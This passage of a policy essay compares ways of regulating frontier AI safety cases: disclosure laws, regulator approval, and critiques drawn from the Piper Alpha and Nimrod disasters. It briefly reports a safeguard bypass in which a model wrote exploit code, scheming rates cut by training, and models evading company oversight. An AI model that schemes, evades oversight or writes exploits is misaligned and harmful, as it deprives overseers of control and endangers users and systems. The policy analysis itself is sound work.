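These conditions fit safety cases less well than privacy policies. A safety case that a company keeps to itself misleads no consumer. A statement also has to be definite enough to be false. "We monitor every internal deployment" meets that condition, but "we aim to monitor appropriately" hardly does. Materiality is probably the hardest condition to meet. People care whether an app sells their location, but few choose a chatbot because of its developer's red line for biological weapons. The FTC would have a better case if business customers had bought the product partly for its safety.

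The theory is also weak against a developer that meant its promise and announces a change before acting on it, because that developer has not obviously deceived anyone. Even when the FTC wins, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically gets an order forbidding the conduct, often for twenty years, which can make a voluntary promise binding, but only after the company has broken it. The FTC can seek civil penalties if the company then violates the order.

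SB 53 and the RAISE Act remove some of these obstacles. Both prohibit a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The attorney general doesn't have to find a consumer who relied on the statement, and can seek a penalty for a first violation.

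Both Acts exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's legislators added this exemption while amending the bill. It seems fair to a company whose monitor failed without anyone noticing. It should help less if the company never checked whether the monitor was running, because its statement would be hard to call reasonable. The exemption does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a developer could make an honest statement about its monitor and still violate that duty because the monitor is off.

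### OpenAI's two frameworks

A developer can write a separate document for these laws, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that its practices that go beyond the law remain in the older Preparedness Framework.

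The newer document does contain some firm commitments. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. It also promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Such a document would be close to a safety case, although OpenAI does not promise to publish it.

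Much of the rest leaves OpenAI room to decide. The document describes three tiers of dangerous ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. But the document doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment". The document calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. The full EU framework may contain more detail, since the Code requires an outline of safeguards for each tier, but the public has only the summary.

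The procedure for changes is more exact. Several senior people and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can propose an update, and the company's lawyers oversee the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not require their approval. It then publishes the changes and the reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days.

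A developer with two documents could put only the safeguards it is sure of in its enforceable legal framework and the more ambitious ones in a voluntary document. If it later dropped an ambitious safeguard, it could argue that it had not modified its legal framework and so owed nobody a justification.

That argument might fail in California, for two reasons. First, the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document, so OpenAI could have made a false statement if it published a practice in the Preparedness Framework and didn't follow it. Second, SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, even though OpenAI has given the legal label to the other document. OpenAI also says that the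 two documents together describe its practices, and the other document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. A court could conclude that the law covers both.

The split also has an innocent explanation. The older document, the Preparedness Framework, is partly a research document, which OpenAI uses to try out ways of managing poorly understood risks. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws, and it doesn't depend on their computing thresholds. If every experimental practice became legally enforceable on publication, OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise it to publish fewer. A separate legal document lets OpenAI keep the Preparedness Framework ambitious.

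Combining the Californian and European requirements in one document is also natural. METR did so in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mostly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. That explains why OpenAI wrote one document for both laws, but not why it left out its voluntary practices.

OpenAI's choice to write two documents has a plausible innocent explanation and does not show bad faith. But outsiders would have more reason to trust the arrangement if OpenAI listed the practices in the Preparedness Framework that it considers legally binding, and publicly explained why whenever it dropped any of the other practices.

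### Weakening the text lawfully

The most serious weakness of this view is that a developer can change the text it has to follow. Suppose a Californian developer no longer wants to pay for the monitor described in its framework. It deletes the sentence about the monitor and, within 30 days, publishes the new version with the justification that the monitor was expensive and caught little. If the justification is true, the developer has complied with SB 53, though its model may now be more dangerous.

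The law gives a developer 30 days after modifying its framework to publish the change. A monitor could therefore be off for almost a month while the published framework still describes it as on. An attorney general might argue that the company was violating the published version during that time, and the company would reply that it had already adopted a new one.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, before SB 53 became law. If the law had applied, it would probably have changed little, because Anthropic had already published the new text and the law would at most have required a fuller justification.

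Laws of this kind can also discourage detailed promises, because a company risks a fine for breaking a specific commitment but not for leaving it out. National Law Review advises developers to make sure that their public commitments match their actual testing, approvals and release practices, to assign an owner to each commitment and to preserve the evidence. Following this advice will probably help a company run its safeguards better, but a company could also follow it by deleting every commitment that it isn't certain to keep.

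Notice is still useful. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the new text and a justification when it makes a material change, so critics like Greenblatt can compare the old and new versions. A company that has to explain a change will sometimes decide it isn't worth the embarrassment. The justification is also a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so a misleading one can itself be a violation. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who tell the attorney general that their company has violated the Act, which makes it riskier for the company to invent a respectable reason for a change that its staff know was made to save money.

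But notice only works if somebody reads the document and can act on it. Customers can leave and legislators can pass a stricter law, but both take time, and the weaker safeguards apply in the meantime.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory's framework has to be state-of-the-art, and its purpose is to ensure that the risks from the company's models are acceptable. A developer that deletes its monitor has to send the AI Office the new text within five business days of confirming it. The office can then ask whether the remaining safeguards are adequate, which California's attorney general has no power to do under SB 53. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, so a company can't defend a poor safeguard just by showing that it followed its own procedures.

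Companies cannot easily escape this by leaving the Code. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Act's duties still apply, and the company would have to show in some other way that it meets them.

In exchange, the EU gives up part of the simplicity that made this view attractive. Staff at the AI Office have to know what an adequate safeguard looks like, knowledge that Californian legislators tried to do without. The office can compare developers with one another, but that helps less if they all weaken the same safeguard, since "state of the art" partly depends on what the leading companies do. Samwald and colleagues also leave the first judgement with the developer, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then assesses its own framework against them. The EU regime therefore lies between holding developers to what they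 publish and requiring a regulator's consent. The Commission can object to a safeguard and ultimately have a model recalled, but the developer does not need its approval before release.

### Models used only inside the company

All three regimes are weakest before a model reaches the public. In California and New York, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company that uses a model only to write its code or run its experiments therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report about it, however capable the model is.

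The states place some requirements on internal use. A framework must cover how the developer decides to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from that use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. National Law Review reports that New York's current deadline is 30 days after the end of each quarter. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the office must agree to it.

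Officials read the summaries in confidence, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these risk assessments, but legislators removed the requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. The duty applies to summaries of "any assessment", so a developer that does little assessment will not have much to submit.

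OpenAI's document may cover less about internal use than the law does. SB 53 requires an account of catastrophic risks from using models internally, "including" the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI applies the processes in its framework to internal models "in some cases", and only for that risk. A model used internally could pose other risks, for example if an employee misused it to plan a cyberattack.

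The EU Code applies earlier, requiring signatories to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, including during development, and to assess the model more thoroughly if the results or an incident call for it. But it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market and when a Model Report needs an update. A developer could hold a model back for a year and use it heavily for research while having to run only the lighter tests.

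In California and New York, a large training run of the kind OpenAI now writes safety cases for could start, go wrong and end without the developer having to publish any report on it.

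## The view that a regulator should approve the case first

A developer covered by SB 53 can drop a safeguard from its framework and explain why afterwards, whereas permissioning would require it to get the regulator's agreement first.

Supporters want prior approval mainly for activities in which one failure could be catastrophic. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and they deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, which is far less than a pandemic would cost. Some releases also cannot be undone. As the South African news site TechCentral points out, no authority can recall or pause a model once its developer has published the weights.

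The burden of proof matters as much as the timing. There is a great deal of doubt about frontier models, so a model is more likely to be released if officials have to show that it is dangerous before they can stop it than if the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Britain adopted permissioning for offshore oil after the deadliest accident in the industry's history. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, took a safety valve off a pump and covered the open pipe with a metal disc. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas leaked past the disc and exploded. The fire killed 167 men, including two rescuers.

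Occidental's written procedure required staff to fill in a permit for every maintenance job, so that nobody would start a machine that someone else had taken apart. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff routinely departed from this procedure. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, but Cullen considered such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

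Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The rules of the time prescribed equipment in detail, so an operator could comply with each of them without anyone asking whether the platform as a whole could survive a large fire. Cullen wanted operators to answer that question in a safety case, subject to the regulator's acceptance. He also wanted to move safety oversight from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for North Sea oil production too, to the Health and Safety Executive.

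Ministers put the scheme into regulations in 1992. Existing installations had until November 1995 to obtain an accepted safety case or stop operating. Under the 2015 regulations, an operator has to show that its management system is adequate and that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and put measures in place to control them. It may not operate a production platform until the regulator has accepted the case.

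The operator must then ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in its current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. Failing to do so is a criminal offence. The regulations allow a narrow defence if following the case would have been worse for safety in the circumstances and there was no time to revise it. Otherwise, an operator that wants to do things differently must revise the case, and the regulator must accept any material revision before it takes effect.

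This duty is what Piper Alpha most obviously lacked. If the duty had applied in 1988 and Occidental's safety case had described the permit procedure, the staff's lax use of that procedure would have put the company in breach well before any gas leaked.

When the regulator accepts a safety case, it judges that the operator's arrangements should meet the legal requirements if the operator carries them out as described. Inspectors check later whether it does. Acceptance doesn't certify that the platform is safe or that every valve works. The operator remains responsible for controlling major hazards throughout. The EU directive behind the 2015 regulations states expressly that acceptance doesn't transfer this responsibility to the regulator, so an operator can't defend itself after an accident by producing its letter of acceptance.

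### What Anthropic proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known call for something similar in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws such as SB 53 while the risks were unclear, because rules written too early could have missed the real dangers. He now thought the risks had arrived. He wanted mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release.

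Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, as his model. An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design meets published standards, and airlines can't put the aircraft into service until the FAA has certified it. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is weaker, because it doesn't require the agency's approval before a release.

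Under the framework, the developer tests its models, publishes the results and regularly engages an independent evaluator. The agency reviews the documents and can step in if it finds one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
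- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The possible remedies range from fines to a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents all this as a set of options for legislators. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it would have no remedy if it thought the developer and the evaluator had both missed something. A British offshore regulator with the same concern could decline to accept the case.

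By November, Anthropic had turned the framework into a private draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or at least 51 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research is no longer a ground for blocking by itself. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Because the government would bear the burden of proof, the proposal now looks more like an emergency injunction than aircraft certification.

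Anthropic's proposal still goes further than the one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes starting with voluntary review by an industry-funded standards body and later requiring models to pass it before release in the United States.

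### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations unless the developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a terrible report. The sponsors seem to have meant this as a first step, because the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days.

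The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, comes closest to permissioning. Sanders and Casar write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system in which the head of the agency decides what counts as "advanced". Individuals who evade the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would cover training, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act barely address. It would also ban superintelligence outright, regardless of the developer's safety case.

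In September, a third group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

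Other bills would let officials intervene in an emergency without requiring approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test involving an unreleased model. However, the bill covers neither incidents during structured testing nor systems that a company doesn't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

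None of these was law at the start of December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought it unclear what AI legislation would result, and President Trump could veto it. Amodei renewed his appeal on 30 November, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

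### Approval without a standard

The United States tried a voluntary form of approval. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic had launched the models days earlier. TechCentral reported that researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same. The department issued the order under export controls, which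 were built for physical goods. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued when Trump signed the order that it really created involuntary licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he took the suspension as confirmation, along with reports that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He added that he was not speaking for OpenAI. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials who would have to apply them. He predicted that they would therefore refuse every general release until they had some standard to rely on. He was probably too pessimistic, since Fable 5 came back, but the next developer couldn't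 learn from its return what would satisfy the government.

The administration finished a testing framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say that one had taken place. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

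| | British offshore platform | Frontier model in the United States, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published regulations and assessment principles | None known in June, a confidential framework by August |
| What the company provides | A safety case | Access to the model, if it agrees |
| Decision | Acceptance of that safety case | No duty to disclose any result |
| What the company must keep true | The procedures and arrangements in the accepted case | Nothing that outsiders can identify |

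Suppose a developer passes the American review and switches off its misuse monitor a month later. On an oil platform, an inspector could check whether the accepted safety case describes the equivalent safeguard. In the American review, officials may have relied on the monitor or may never have asked about it. Unless they wrote down what they relied on and gave it to the developer, there is no approved basis for the developer to breach. The government can still intervene, as it did with Fable 5, but it would be making a new decision rather than enforcing the earlier one.

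Britain's offshore regulator doesn't routinely publish operators' safety cases, and a secret approval of an AI developer's case could also be enforceable if the developer had a written copy of the conditions. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the government held rival companies to the same conditions. Published criteria make that comparison possible, and they let a developer build its case before spending money on a model that officials will reject.

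The episode is a poor test of the permissioning its supporters propose, because there was no statute and no safety case to accept. It shows fairly well what officials do when a model frightens them and they have no procedure to follow.

### Would a regulator be any good at it?

Ball doubted that the administration could write a good standard soon. Nobody he knew there had frontier AI experience. Officials had fired a new head of the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within days, and had reportedly ordered the rest of its staff to stop work.

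A government can hire staff, and Britain gave its offshore regulator several years to work through the existing platforms. Permissioning also requires less knowledge than writing detailed rules, for the reasons Buhl and colleagues gave. Anthropic would have independent evaluators do much of the technical work, but it concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet.

The science is a harder problem than the staffing. Engineers already understood how gas burns when Cullen wrote his report, but AISI's staff wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Semafor suspected that the White House was keeping its framework quiet because no real standard existed. A regulator that applied the burden of proof strictly would have to refuse nearly everything, while one under pressure to be reasonable would accept weak arguments and make them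 look more credible. Until the arguments improve, permissioning is likely to work as a moratorium or as a formality. Sanders and Casar might be content with a moratorium, but Amodei is not asking for one.

Delay would also be expensive because, as Ball points out, a developer recoups much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, and review would use up some of that time. The original offshore regulations required an operator to submit its case at least six months before starting. That wait is tolerable for a platform that will run for decades, but a frontier model might be out of date by the end of it. Ball also argues that developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use their models.

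A company's lost revenue is a weak objection if the danger is real, but the point about learning is good. A regulator could partly address it by first accepting a case for release to a small group of users, and later one for wider release. Ball also dislikes this approach, because he fears that the early users would be companies and agencies that are already powerful. He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely when only a few organisations have the best models.

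### Who gains from the power to refuse

When Amodei published his essay, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Noah favoured regulation but warned against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). Preparing a safety case costs money whatever a company's size, and a standard based on the leading developers' current methods would be easiest for those developers to meet.

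Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies. Its framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That protects universities and most start-ups, but a well-funded challenger could pass the spending threshold before it had sold anything. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by having someone other than the incumbents write the criteria, though the incumbents currently employ most of the people who know how to write them.

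People across the spectrum worry about political misuse, and the Fable 5 suspension gave them an example. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that becomes inconvenient. Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already has this power, and that Congress could require evidence and court oversight for its use. Amodei asked for protection against favouritism. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and its draft bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

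These protections move the burden of proof away from the developer by limiting what officials may consider and requiring them to prove facts to a judge. Congress could avoid some of this by keeping the requirement for prior approval and giving a refused developer a quick appeal, judged against published criteria. The regulator would have to explain its refusal, but it wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

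The choice of regulator matters too. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both give the power to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Cullen took offshore safety away from a department that both promoted and regulated the industry.

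## The view that binding safety cases reward paperwork

A regulator that approves a safety case depends on the developer to describe the faults in its own system. Sceptics think that developers are less willing to look for those faults, or to write them down, when the safety case is legally binding.

Suppose an engineer drafting a safety case discovers that the misuse monitor works badly in a few languages. She would probably say so in an internal memo, because she wants a colleague to fix it. In a binding safety case, the same sentence could delay the regulator's consent, and after an accident a prosecutor could use it to show that the company knew. The company's lawyers will prefer a sentence about the monitor's average performance, which is true but hides the problem from the regulator.

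Having to show that a system is safe causes problems even when everyone is candid. People look for evidence of safety and can stop once they have enough to satisfy the reviewer. They would have no such stopping point if they had to find out how the system could fail.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The sceptics' main example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, with all 14 people on board. On 2 September 2006, it refuelled in mid-air on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* (2016), the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar. They couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. Radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and a pilot flying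 above reported that the aircraft had exploded.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

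The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

| Organisation | Its job | What Haddon-Cave found |
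|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | It left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team for the Nimrod | Manage the work, then deal with the remaining risks | It put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully and signed them off |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | It sent a badly briefed person to the critical meeting and signed off without reading any of the reports |

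The safety case listed the duct, the danger that most likely killed the crew, as hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. BAE left it open and unclassified, and the MOD team later rated it "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case was handed over and signed off during a PowerPoint session. None of the operators or engineers at the aircraft's home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed.

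Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as a formality. The MOD was also trying to cut its support costs by 20% in five years, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the review, describes how safety became a lower priority. BAE responded that the cause of the accident would never be known for certain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

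Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, and listed a dozen faults. Consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process that had produced a safety case rather than its substance. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Cullen, who had proposed safety cases for oil platforms a decade earlier, found that railway companies wrote theirs mainly to satisfy the regulations.

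Haddon-Cave still wanted the MOD to keep safety cases. He called them invaluable when used properly, and he believed that a careful one would have prevented the loss of XV230. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Later that year, in a statement titled *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent airworthiness authority. The MOD eventually rejected risk cases, but *MASSC Issue 3*, the manual of the new authority (the MAA), has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod.

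### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposes safety-case regulation in the United States. She advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were saying that safety cases would solve the industry's problems. She examined the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and summarised her arguments in a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers.

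Leveson's first argument is that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, leads to incorrect safety cases. She thinks most of the published ones she has seen are incorrect. On the same list, Andrew Rae summarised another of her worries, that the regulator adopts the author's mindset rather than acting as an adversary. Leveson would instead require every company to follow a set process. She argues that this avoids the bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator and can't leave out negative evidence.

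Other engineers were unconvinced. Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported that researchers had found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

The longest reply came from Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop Britain's offshore regime and so was defending his own work. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge offshore safety cases so rigorously. He also questions Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines. One organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, he argues, so it can prescribe how to keep them safe, but oil platforms differ too much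 for that.

Leveson is right that the people who write a safety case shouldn't choose which evidence to present. But hardly anyone knows what a set process for frontier models should include, which is the same weakness Buhl and colleagues saw in fixed rules. Regulators could still use part of her idea by making every developer run a fixed set of tests and report all the results, including those that don't support the safety case.

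### Do safety-case regimes reduce accidents?

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source and says the published North Sea figures don't support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show what the regime changed.

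A later study by Acheampong and colleagues used statistics on hydrocarbon releases, the oil and gas leaks that can lead to a fire like the one on Piper Alpha. Releases from British installations fell significantly between 1995 and 2011, even after the researchers controlled for installation type, age and location, water depth and other factors. They credit operators and the regulator with reducing major hazards in line with the regime's principles. Energy Voice reported that the researchers had found "very little" earlier empirical evidence linking the regime to safety.

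This is encouraging but inconclusive. British platforms needed an accepted safety case by November 1995, so the study covers almost none of the time before the regime. Operators also bought better equipment and learned from Piper Alpha during those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to safety cases. Leaks are also only a warning sign of disasters, which are too rare to count usefully.

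Most of the remaining evidence is opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted they were worth the cost.

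Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, though they add that few other safety methods have better evidence. Companies rarely publish safety cases or share data, and no manager will pay to certify the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. The three argue that researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, since money spent on a safety case is likely to come from some other safety activity.

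### What AI developers left out

Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which asks whether AI researchers borrowed the methods of safety cases or mainly the name. Feakins and colleagues note that much of the argument for using safety cases in AI rests on their use in other industries. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that precedent no longer supports using safety cases in AI.

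Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire it. Most work on frontier AI addresses only whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and relies largely on tests that failed to find a problem. An aircraft maker also tests its planes, but the tests are only one part of its argument that a plane is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it.

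They found other omissions. Safety engineers begin by listing the hazards, meaning everything that could cause harm, while AI researchers often start from a few catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides that.

Safety engineers also record the risk that remains after every precaution and who decided to accept it. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that reduced scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. A named person should then have to explain why the remaining scheming is acceptable.

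Feakins and colleagues credit AI researchers with rigorous testing and don't accuse them of writing rubber-stamp documents, but they warn that the current approach could turn into "paper safety", much as Haddon-Cave described. They find the same worry in Greenblatt, who complains that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They think a proper safety case would consist largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

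OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of this criticism, but they cover only training. A model could therefore have one safety case for its training and another for its release, with nobody responsible for the whole. Feakins and colleagues object to this division because decisions made in training affect which risks appear later.

### Robinson's argument from culture

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned in 2026. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he wrote that people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several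 layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". thezvi went further than Robinson on rules, arguing that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture. He also thought even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence.

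The Nimrod case supports Robinson's argument. The MOD had regulations, a safety management plan and an independent adviser, but none of them helped because the people involved didn't take the work seriously. However, Robinson's own examples, nuclear plants and airlines, developed their safety cultures under regulators that could shut them down. His argument is therefore a reason to worry about how a company will follow a law, but little reason to do without one.

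### What the failures count against

The loss of the Nimrod is weak evidence against safety cases in general, since Haddon-Cave found that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. It also shows little about a regulator's power to refuse consent, because the MOD operated the Nimrod, commissioned its safety case and accepted it without having to convince an outside body. In that respect, the arrangement was closer to a developer approving its own safety case than to Britain's offshore regime.

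This objection is strongest where review is weak. Haddon-Cave blamed both the MOD team and QinetiQ for not reading BAE's reports properly, when they could have found H73 in them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest, as an example of what future research might show, that safety cases may help only when their authors expect a regulator to review them rigorously. If so, a law that requires safety cases without paying for competent reviewers will mostly produce paperwork.

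Better review only partly answers the worry about candour. A reviewer can question a hazard the author listed, but will often miss one the author left out. No regulator was involved when BAE hid unfinished work from a customer whose signature it needed. A research team at OpenAI that needs its managers' permission to start a training run has the same temptation, though legal penalties would make the consequences more serious.

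### Remedies that sceptics accept

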